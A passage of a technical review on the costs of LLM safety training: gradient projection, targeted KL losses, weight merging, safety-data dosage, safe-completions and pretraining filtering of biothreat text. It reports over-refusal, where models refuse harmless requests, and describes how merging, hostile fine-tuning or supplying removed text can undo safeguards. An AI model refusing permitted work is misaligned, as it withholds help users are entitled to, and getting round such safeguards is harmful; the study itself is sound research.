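| MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| MATH | 27.6% → 27.1% | 74.8% → 75.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |
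| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 13.4% → 13.4% | 24.1% → 24.1% |

The mathematics examples in K came from the same dataset as the GSM8K test, so the GSM8K result partly tests whether the method protects performance on the kind of problem it was given. The MATH and LiveCodeBench results are better evidence that the protection extends beyond those problems. Llama's lower AlpacaEval score could reflect over-refusal, which none of the paper's benchmarks measures separately.

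Projection also took less time than a KL penalty. A training step on Llama took 81 seconds with neither method, 85 with projection and 108 with the KL term, which also needs the frozen model's predictions. But when Niu and colleagues increased the sample in K from 500 to 2,000 examples, general capability improved and safety declined, because fewer directions remained free for safety training.

### Limiting the KL term to safety tokens

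Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, try to leave general capability alone by training on only a small part of the model's output. Their KL term pulls the model towards a safer version of itself, so it is part of the safety loss and doesn't anchor the model to its old behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Compare the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal.
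2. Add that direction to the activations of a frozen copy. This copy, the teacher, refuses almost everything, including harmless requests.
3. Let the teacher refuse harmless requests, and count which tokens the added direction makes much more likely. Keep the 50 tokens with the highest counts.
4. Let the model in training answer 100 harmful requests, and move its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

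At each position in an answer, the loss is

Σ P(v) log(P(v)/P_teacher(v)), summed over the 50 chosen tokens

The chosen tokens depend on how much of each refusal the researchers examine. They get words such as "I" and "Sorry" when they examine only the first token, but words such as "illegal" and "harmful" become prominent when they examine the first seven.

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for SafeSteer and for their rerun of NSPO. Attack success is averaged over seven tests, and capability over five, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

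| Model | Attack success before | After NSPO | After SafeSteer | Capability before | After NSPO | After SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 1.18% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 4.68% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 5.35% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

SafeSteer lowered average capability by less than a point on three models and raised it slightly on Qwen2.5-7B. However, it improved safety only modestly on the two Llama models, so their small capability losses are less impressive than they would be after a large change in behaviour.

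The rerun raises more serious doubts about NSPO, which had almost no effect on safety in three of the four models. Its near-zero capability loss there may mean only that training had changed very little. A different judge doesn't easily explain the conflict with the original results, because Li and colleagues scored most of the answers with the same safety classifier that NSPO uses as its reward. However, NSPO is a rival to their own method, and different training settings could have made it ineffective.

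Restricting the loss to 50 tokens helped preserve capability. When Li and colleagues used the whole vocabulary, the average of MATH and HumanEval scores was lower on all four models, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to 1 cut Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success further, to 0.21%, but lowered its capability average from 69.2 to 66.1.

The results also depend on which tokens are chosen. When Li and colleagues selected them from the ordinary model's answers instead of the teacher's refusals, they mostly got formatting tokens. Training on those raised the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on Llama-3-8B from 1% to 75%. The teacher also refuses harmless requests, but none of the benchmarks specifically tests for over-refusal.

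### Weight merging

Weight merging works after training has finished. If θ₀ is the set of weights before safety training and θ₁ is the set afterwards, the merged model is

θ_merged = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The merged model is the old model at α = 0 and the safety-trained model at α = 1. According to *ACLArena* (2026), averaging the weights is meaningful because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay in a connected region of weight space.

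*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes the simplest expectation, which is that averaging two models' weights preserves what they share and weakens what only one of them has. The paper finds exceptions, but the rule suggests that merging a safety-trained model with its original may weaken the new refusals, which only the safety-trained model has, while preserving the general skills that survived training.

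Lin and colleagues tested weight averaging after RLHF on OpenLLaMA-3B, using helpfulness and harmlessness data and measuring alignment by a reward model's score. As training went on, the reward rose while translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. They compared averaging with other remedies, including stopping early, penalising weight change, LoRA and matching the old model's outputs. All of these reduced the capability loss but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave nearly the best trade-off throughout.

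They also found that the effect of averaging depends on which layers are averaged. They divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged the two versions' weights in one group at a time. Averaging the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and performance on general tasks. They suggest that early layers represent basic features of language that both kinds of task use, so combining two versions gives the model a more varied set of useful features. They support this with a proof for a much simpler, one-layer classifier.

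Their full method gives each group its own ratio:

θ_merged,k = (1 − α_k)θ₀,k + α_kθ₁,k, for k = 1, 2, 3

It keeps the average of the three ratios constant and searches for the combination with the highest reward. On Zephyr-7B, reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2, compared with the unmerged model. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, but with 805 prompts this difference could be due to chance. Using more groups raised the reward but worsened reading comprehension.

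These results provide little evidence about refusals, because a reward for helpful and harmless answers can rise for many reasons. Sun and colleagues measured safety directly. In their experiments, merging kept only 48% of Qwen's gain on StrongReject and recovered 63% of its loss on IFEval.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found an even greater loss of safety. They merged pretrained models with the finished assistants built from them, so their results reflect all of post-training. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The table shows results for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B, merged along a slightly curved path between the two sets of weights.

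| Weight on the assistant | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | 42.4% | 19.4% | 0.02 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 47.5% | 0.27 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 76.2% | 0.43 | 58.2 |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8% | 77.1% | 0.53 | 86.4 |

The equal mixture was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either original model, and much less overconfident than the assistant. But it lost almost all of the assistant's gain on ToxiGen, a toxicity test. Moving a tenth of the way back towards the pretrained model removed 65% of that gain, while lowering IFEval by less than a point. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same step lowered the ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1 and IFEval from 71.4% to 56.8%.

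ToxiGen doesn't test refusal, and the pretrained Gemma model and the three mixtures closest to it all scored exactly 43.2, which suggests a floor effect. Even so, a developer who chose a mixture by its general benchmark scores could lose a lot of safety without noticing. Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk when the pretrained model is already public. That is a reasonable point about misuse, but it doesn't help a company that wants its own assistant to behave safely.

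### Does anchoring keep the change shallow?

A model can easily learn refusals without changing on ordinary text if training adds a small refusal mechanism and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Later fine-tuning could then remove that mechanism. If anchoring the model to its original behavior encourages this solution, it protects capability but makes the refusals easier to remove.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* provides the most direct evidence. Its imitation experiment used KL divergence, as many retain losses do, to train a model to match the outputs of one without the forbidden knowledge. The trained model learned to match those outputs but still relearned the knowledge much faster than the model it imitated.

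But a randomly initialised network, trained with the same KL loss to match the same outputs, picked up the knowledge about as slowly as the model it had copied. The loss therefore doesn't by itself make a change shallow. It is equally low whether a network lacks the knowledge or only suppresses it, so the depth of the change depends on the starting weights. An output-based retain loss allows a deep change but doesn't push training towards one.

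Anchoring and durability can coexist. TAR's training combined a retain loss with the simulated attacks that made it durable. But its MMLU score still fell a long way, so adding an anchor to a durable method doesn't guarantee that it will preserve capability.

Gradient projection is harder to judge. Niu and colleagues' plots suggest that NSPO moved the parameters further than GRPO did, with or without a KL penalty, and changed internal representations more on harmful prompts. This counts against the idea that protecting capability requires small changes, although Chen and colleagues found that total weight movement is a poor predictor of durability.

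In theory, NSPO's safety update should also have some resistance to harmless fine-tuning, because the gradient of a layer's weights points along the layer's input. Fine-tuning on data like the examples in K should therefore mostly leave the null-space directions, and the safety update in them, unchanged. Hostile fine-tuning uses harmful inputs, which can change the weights along those directions, so there is no comparable reason to expect NSPO to protect against it.

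The objection applies most clearly to weight merging, which deliberately reverses part of the safety update. Attackers could also use merging, since anyone who can download both a pretrained model and its assistant can mix them without any training. Hu and colleagues found that on Gemma, mixing in 10% of the pretrained model removed most of the measured gain on ToxiGen.

Most of the evidence needed to settle the question is missing. The main experiments on NSPO, SafeSteer and Sun and colleagues' projection method test the models with prompts but don't fine-tune them again. Sun and colleagues found that projection lowered the success rate of an attack that automatically searches for a harmful prompt, from 32% to 26% after supervised training and from 54% to 24% after preference training. This is encouraging, but the circuit breaker results showed that resistance to prompts is a poor guide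 to resistance to fine-tuning. TAR and the distillation experiments measured capability and durability together, but mainly for the removal of knowledge. A direct test for refusals would be to train several models with different values of λ, match them on initial safety, and compare their general capability and how quickly fine-tuning makes them comply with harmful requests.

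## How do the amount and share of safety data affect helpfulness?

A few hundred to a few thousand safety examples in post-training can make a small model much safer without visibly lowering its benchmark scores. Adding more examples often makes the model refuse more harmless requests, but the content of the examples can matter more than their number. There is little evidence that more safety data makes the change deeper.

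### Early dose experiments

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. 500 to 1,000 of these examples were enough to make the models' answers substantially less harmful. LLaMA-7B's scores on reading, science and everyday physics questions hardly changed, and the changes in its AlpacaEval win rate were small relative to the noise in that test.

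| Safety examples added | BoolQ (reading) | OpenBookQA (science) | PIQA (everyday physics) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 34.8% | 79.7% | 30.2% |
| 500 | 77.1% | 34.8% | 79.5% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 35.2% | 79.3% | 30.8% |
| 2,000 | 77.1% | 34.6% | 79.3% | 33.0% |

On 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, however, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overcautious more than half the time. Bianchi and colleagues didn't test larger amounts. They are certain that enough safety training would damage a model, but their experiment doesn't show how much it would take.

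Meta tested far more data for *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on its second generation of open models. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples, so safety data made up at most about a tenth of the mixture. Safety improved as more was added, while the average helpfulness score from a reward model stayed constant. Meta suggests this is because the model already had enough helpfulness data.

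Meta also found that false refusals became more common as it added safety data. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, they rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked harmful, they rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model responded with a warning about cocaine. The model also failed on a few prompts that didn't look harmful. One asked it to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version with all the safety data replied that such opinions were inappropriate in a professional setting. That answer got a helpfulness score of 0.04, compared with 0.81 for the answer from the version with half the data.

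The right proportion of safety data also depends on model size. Meta's next report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), found that 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion than 70-billion-parameter ones to become comparably safe. Smaller models were also harder to make safe without adding false refusals.

### Why benchmark scores can stay flat

Over-refusal mostly affects a narrow set of prompts, and few of them appear in general benchmarks. Suppose 1% of a test's questions resemble harmful requests, and the refusal rate on them rises from 15% to 27%. The overall score can then fall by at most 0.01 × 12 = 0.12 percentage points, which is far too little to detect. Multiple-choice tests scored by answer probabilities would not show even this drop.

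Safety data can also teach a model a misleading shortcut. If every training example containing the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the word alone is enough to predict the right response. The model can learn to refuse whenever the word appears, and no example teaches it to distinguish killing a person from killing weeds. It may still know how to kill weeds, and would answer if the question were worded differently.

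### Newer studies of dose and mixture

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the effect of the amount of safety data from the effect of its wording. They split each safety response into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason for refusing, then fine-tuned base models on either part or both. The main experiment used 256 safety examples with 1,024 general ones, and another raised the number of safety examples to 2,048. The table shows how often each model fully answered the harmless XSTest prompts as the number of safety examples rose.

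| Model | Refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 16% | 39% → 35% | 71% → 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% → 41% | 49% → 43% | 75% → 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 40% | 44% → 42% | 68% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 65% → 54% |

These rates are low partly because the judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. Even so, the extra bare refusals reduced helpfulness when there was little safety left to gain. With 256 examples, every version already complied with 5% or less of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test.

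Kim and Kim compared general capability only at the smallest amount of safety data. Average scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, differed by at most 1.5 points between the three versions of each model. All three versions were trained on safety data, so the comparison doesn't measure the alignment tax.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures with 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% safety examples. Larger shares made the models safer but gradually less useful, and at the highest shares usefulness fell noticeably with no meaningful gain in immediate safety. But every mixture had 1,000 safety examples, so raising the share from 10% to 80% meant cutting the general instructions from 9,000 to 250. The models may have become less useful simply because they had less practice at following instructions. The researchers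 also used a crude measure of usefulness, which was how much of an answer's wording matched a reference answer.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports the same trade-off for a fixed set of 4,000 safety examples. When training changed all of the model's weights, raising the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples reduced the loss of general capability but also reduced the gain in safety. The paper recommends LoRA to avoid the loss, but LoRA did not protect instruction-following in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

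More safety data doesn't always improve safety. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that adding openly harmful requests to the training data kept improving safety on similar requests, but stopped helping with requests whose harm was only implied. About 13,000 examples of the two kinds were enough for good results, and much larger amounts made the model less helpful. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers mixed safety examples into mathematics training for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A small number of examples from one dataset greatly reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With another dataset, safety got worse as the share of safety examples rose, possibly because many were poor quality. Where safety improved, over-refusal generally increased.

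The amount of safety data seems to affect reasoning ability less than the kind of data does. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on 100 and 1,000 safety examples. The larger set made the models much safer and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but their reasoning scores stayed stable. Huang and colleagues also used 1,000 examples, and found that reasoning ability dropped sharply when the examples contained almost no reasoning.

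### Contrasting harmless examples

Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can keep a model from refusing because of a single word. If half the training prompts containing "kill" are harmless and receive ordinary answers, the model has to use the rest of the sentence to decide whether to refuse. *FalseReject* (2025) provides training data of this kind.

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, models trained only on safety data had attack success rates of 1.3% to 2.0%, but refused up to 54.7% of harmless test prompts. Adding just 100 harmless examples to the training data greatly reduced these refusals but raised attack success rates to between 4.0% and 7.3%.

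*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the effect of adding harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts alone, using either the hardest ones or a random selection, then repeated the training with an equal number of the harmless prompts mixed in.

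| Result for the 8-billion-parameter model | Harmful prompts only | With harmless prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, hardest prompts | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Attack success, random prompts | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | 74–84% | 30–51% |
| Refusal of plain harmless prompts | 32–36% | 14–17% |

A model that refuses one in seven plain harmless requests is still badly overcautious, although the trade-off looks favourable. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the prompts' resemblance to jailbreaks, because ordinary harmless prompts might have helped too.

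There is no standard ratio of safety data to other data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried several combinations and got the best balance from 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples aimed at over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model. Over-refusal didn't consistently rise or fall as that share increased, and the curve bent at 40% to 50%.

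### Changing the target response

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by changing what the model learns to say to a harmful request. In Kim and Kim's experiment with 256 safety examples, removing the stock refusal and leaving only the reason raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of full answers to harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. Moving the refusal to the end raised it to 60%. The rate was 80% when the reasons named the specific request and 66% when they mentioned only "such a request". One-sentence reasons worked about as well as longer ones, so length doesn't explain the benefit.

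The benefit also appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered 75% of the harmless prompts after training on reasons and 38% after training on bare refusals. Safety sometimes fell slightly. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 6% after training on reasons alone and 2% after training on either of the other two versions.

Zhang and colleagues did not find the same reduction in over-refusal. When they trained Llama-3-8B on responses that explained why each request was harmful, it refused 9.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 9.2% after training on fixed refusals. They used nine general examples for every safety example, whereas Kim and Kim used four. Zhang and colleagues' judge also didn't count a disclaimer as a refusal. Over-refusal was already below 10% with fixed refusals, so there was less room to reduce it by changing the wording.

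OpenAI changed the target more thoroughly with safe-completions, which it introduced in GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead rewarded each response according to

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 would earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows, or to suggest a safe alternative.

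In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini the same amount of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, although those models differed in many other ways. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
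| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled result is good evidence that developers can make a model more helpful on sensitive topics without reducing the amount of safety training. However, the gains under automatic grading were small for harmless and ambiguous requests. The largest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious requests, where safety advice or a safe alternative scored higher than a bare refusal. Much of the improvement was therefore in how the model declined. The paper doesn't report general capability benchmarks or test whether the new behaviour survives later fine-tuning.

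### Safety and helpfulness training in sequence

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, so it can cause harm directly. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, helpfulness, or one after the other. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky, such as raising a patient's medication without being told the new dose. All training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two recorded responses.

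Plaut measured how much of the first stage survived the second with a persistence ratio. For safety it is

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

where "both stages" means safety training first. A ratio of 1 means that helpfulness training took away none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it took away all of it. For example, if the three safety scores in the order of the formula's first three terms were 2.26, 1.0 and 2.5, the ratio would be 1.26/1.5 = 0.84. The ratio for helpfulness swaps the two goals and the order of training. The table gives results for weaker and stronger penalties on moving away from the model at the start of each stage.

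| Model | Safety persistence (weaker, stronger penalty) | Helpfulness persistence (weaker, stronger penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93, 0.89 | −0.10, −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.40, 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88, 1.05 | −0.12, 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.11, 0.04 |

The effects of safety training mostly persisted through later helpfulness training, but later safety training erased almost all the effects of helpfulness training. In either order, the agent ended up cautious and less helpful than one trained only for helpfulness. Across all training configurations, gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once followed the same linear trend, though Plaut had much less data for that version. The training data did contain better strategies, such as using tools to find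 out what is safe and then finishing the task.

The helpfulness score measures whether the agent completed the task, so a lower score may reflect caution rather than lost ability. The persistence result is limited evidence of durability, because Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, and because the study didn't test hostile fine-tuning. DPO alone doesn't make safety durable. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B to respond safely, harmful responses fell to about 0.1%, but rose to 75% after supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

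### Does more safety data make the change deeper?

None of these studies shows that a very large volume of post-training safety data produces a deep change in internal representations. Most of the controlled experiments used at most a few thousand examples and mainly measured the models' outputs. Meta's experiment used up to about 100,000 examples but measured only outputs. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same development programme, is a discouraging case, because Qi and colleagues found its safety training shallow and easy to undo.

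Zhang and colleagues' mixture experiment is the best evidence that more safety training might help, but it kept the number of safety examples fixed, so it doesn't show the effect of adding more. As the share of safety examples rose, safety after later fine-tuning improved faster than safety before it.

Some of their other results suggest that repeating a stock refusal mainly strengthens a habit. Llama-3-8B learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, reproducing either almost perfectly within roughly 100 training steps. The effect of training on responses that explained the harm lasted somewhat better. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful responses rose from 35% to 61% with explanations and from 42% to 80% with fixed refusals.

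Zhang and colleagues also used a probe on the model's internal representations to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. It was about 99.7% accurate after either kind of safety training, but it did equally well on the base model. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the probe may have relied on topic or phrasing rather than harmfulness. This result can't show whether safety training changed the representations in other ways.

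Researchers still need to train copies of one model on different numbers of varied safety examples, say 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million, with the same general data each time. They would then need to measure changes in internal representations, general capability, over-refusal and resistance to hostile fine-tuning. Without this experiment, there is no good basis for assuming that a developer can make refusals durable just by adding more refusal examples.

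## What does filtering hazardous documents out of pretraining cost?

Filtering hazardous documents out of a pretraining corpus can add less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model, and the best-documented experiments found no clear loss of general capability. But those experiments were unlikely to detect a loss of expert knowledge close to the removed subject, where a loss is most likely. Companies that filter their data have published very little about how filtering affects the models they release.

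### Blocklist and classifier

The fullest public account comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text related to biological threats. They used two checks:

1. **Blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on threat-related biology and judged which were relevant. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral evolution". The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of them.
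2. **Classifier.** ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document in chunks. If it gave any chunk a hazard probability above 0.0105, the filter removed the document.

The threshold is very low because the researchers preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones.

In pretraining, both main versions of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 34.5 million of 410 million (8.42%). The versions differed only in midtraining. The strong filter again used the blocklist alone and removed 9.36% of documents. The weak filter used both checks and removed 4.96%. It replaced these with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

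Every model was still trained on 550 billion tokens. If the removed pretraining documents were of average length, about 9% of the remaining text had to appear twice to replace them. The true figure may be higher, since a long document is more likely to contain two listed terms.

Most of the removed text was probably harmless. On a labelled mixture of papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, only 0.94% of pretraining documents failed both checks, so the classifier rated about nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed as more likely harmless than hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with this milder filter but reported no scores for it, so it isn't clear whether removing 0.94% would have been enough.

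The discarded documents included a review of the role of infections in Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, and a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic. Rathi and Radford point out that document filters have to discard harmless text to catch short hazardous passages, which is one reason they favor filtering individual tokens.

### Benchmark results

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, but many of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers therefore reported results on the other 868 questions and on a cloze-format version. They measured general capability with MMLU, PIQA (everyday physics), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (sentence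 completion).

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP biology, hard to guess | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both checks (the weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
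| Both checks | Both checks | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 57.4% |
| Both checks | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% | 56.2% |

Filtering lowered the cloze scores to about chance, but removed at most half of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions. On the full set of 1,273 questions, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 39.9% with the strong filter and 41.2% with the weak one. Part of the remaining score came from guessing, since the filtered models still got 49% and 57% of the easily guessed questions right.

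The weak filter appears to have improved general capability by 1.8 points, but almost all of this came from LAMBADA, where scores were unstable. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in the first set of results and 51.9% in a second. After the researchers briefly fine-tuned both models on multiple-choice questions, they scored 61.6% and 61.7% on LAMBADA. The gap in hazardous knowledge stayed at almost 10 points, which is good evidence that the filtered model lacked the knowledge and wasn't just less familiar with the test format.

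### Compute and machine time

Creating and applying the most expensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²² for training one model:

2.62 × 10²⁰ / 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.0083, or 0.83%

About half of this went to generating artificial text to train the classifier. Using the classifier only in midtraining reduced the total to 0.61%.

The overhead looks larger in machine time. The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours it took to train a model. The blocklist runs on ordinary processors, so some of the GPUs may have been idle for part of the filtering run. A developer needs to filter a corpus only once to train many models on it.

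### Durability, and what it costs legitimate users

To test how durable the effect of filtering was, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for two passes over 24,453 papers, including those the WMDP questions were based on. The fine-tuning used 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, and took around 17 hours on two GPUs. They report in a separate summary that every model's WMDP score rose, but the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered one. Training on Wikipedia text, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

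In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues added an attack that used the removed text itself. They fine-tuned on 150 million tokens from the 80,000 midtraining documents that the classifier had rated most hazardous. This restored less knowledge than fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The researchers expect the gap to narrow if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

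An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run 10,000, so the protection depends largely on how hard it is to find good data. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing the WMDP datasets and tests. They describe the filtered models as resistant to tampering but not immune, because enough high-quality text should eventually restore the knowledge.

Legitimate users face the same obstacle. If a vaccine laboratory trained the filtered model on 300 million tokens of specialist virology papers, the model might still know less virology than one trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't estimate how much training would close the gap, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures this for models trained on protein sequences.

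O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with incorrect facts, then mixed the results into midtraining. This made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject on one test, but it often raised their WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a threat-related paper. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the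 model and supplied the text.

This is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download and connect to a search tool, although an attacker could also read the search results without the model. A company that controls access could use the same property to reduce how much capability trusted users lose to filtering. It could give trusted biologists a model connected to a library of sensitive papers, and withhold the library from everyone else. The filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one even when given the abstract, so a library might not fully replace the missing knowledge.

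### Anthropic's paired models

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested a broader filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. To give both the same number of examples, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. The filtered model therefore saw new text in place of what was removed, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had to repeat old text. The Anthropic result applies best to developers with enough extra text to replace what they filter out.

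A small fine-tuned language model scored every document, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly better at sorting artificial test documents but too expensive to run on the whole corpus. When the researchers used it to double-check the small model's decisions, the hazardous-knowledge score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real pretraining text. If so, a filter's accuracy on such documents is a poor guide to how well it will work in practice.

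At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance, which is 25%:

- unfiltered: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- filtered: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 0.33

The filter therefore removed a third of the measurable knowledge, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. If the ±0.4 margins are standard errors, the one-third reduction has a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. The margins probably leave out the noise from the choice of questions, since that noise alone would give a score of about a third on all 3,668 WMDP questions a standard error of 0.8 points. Even so, a fall of 2.9 points is unlikely to be chance. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the above-chance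 score on the full set of WMDP biology questions, though the models and questions were different.

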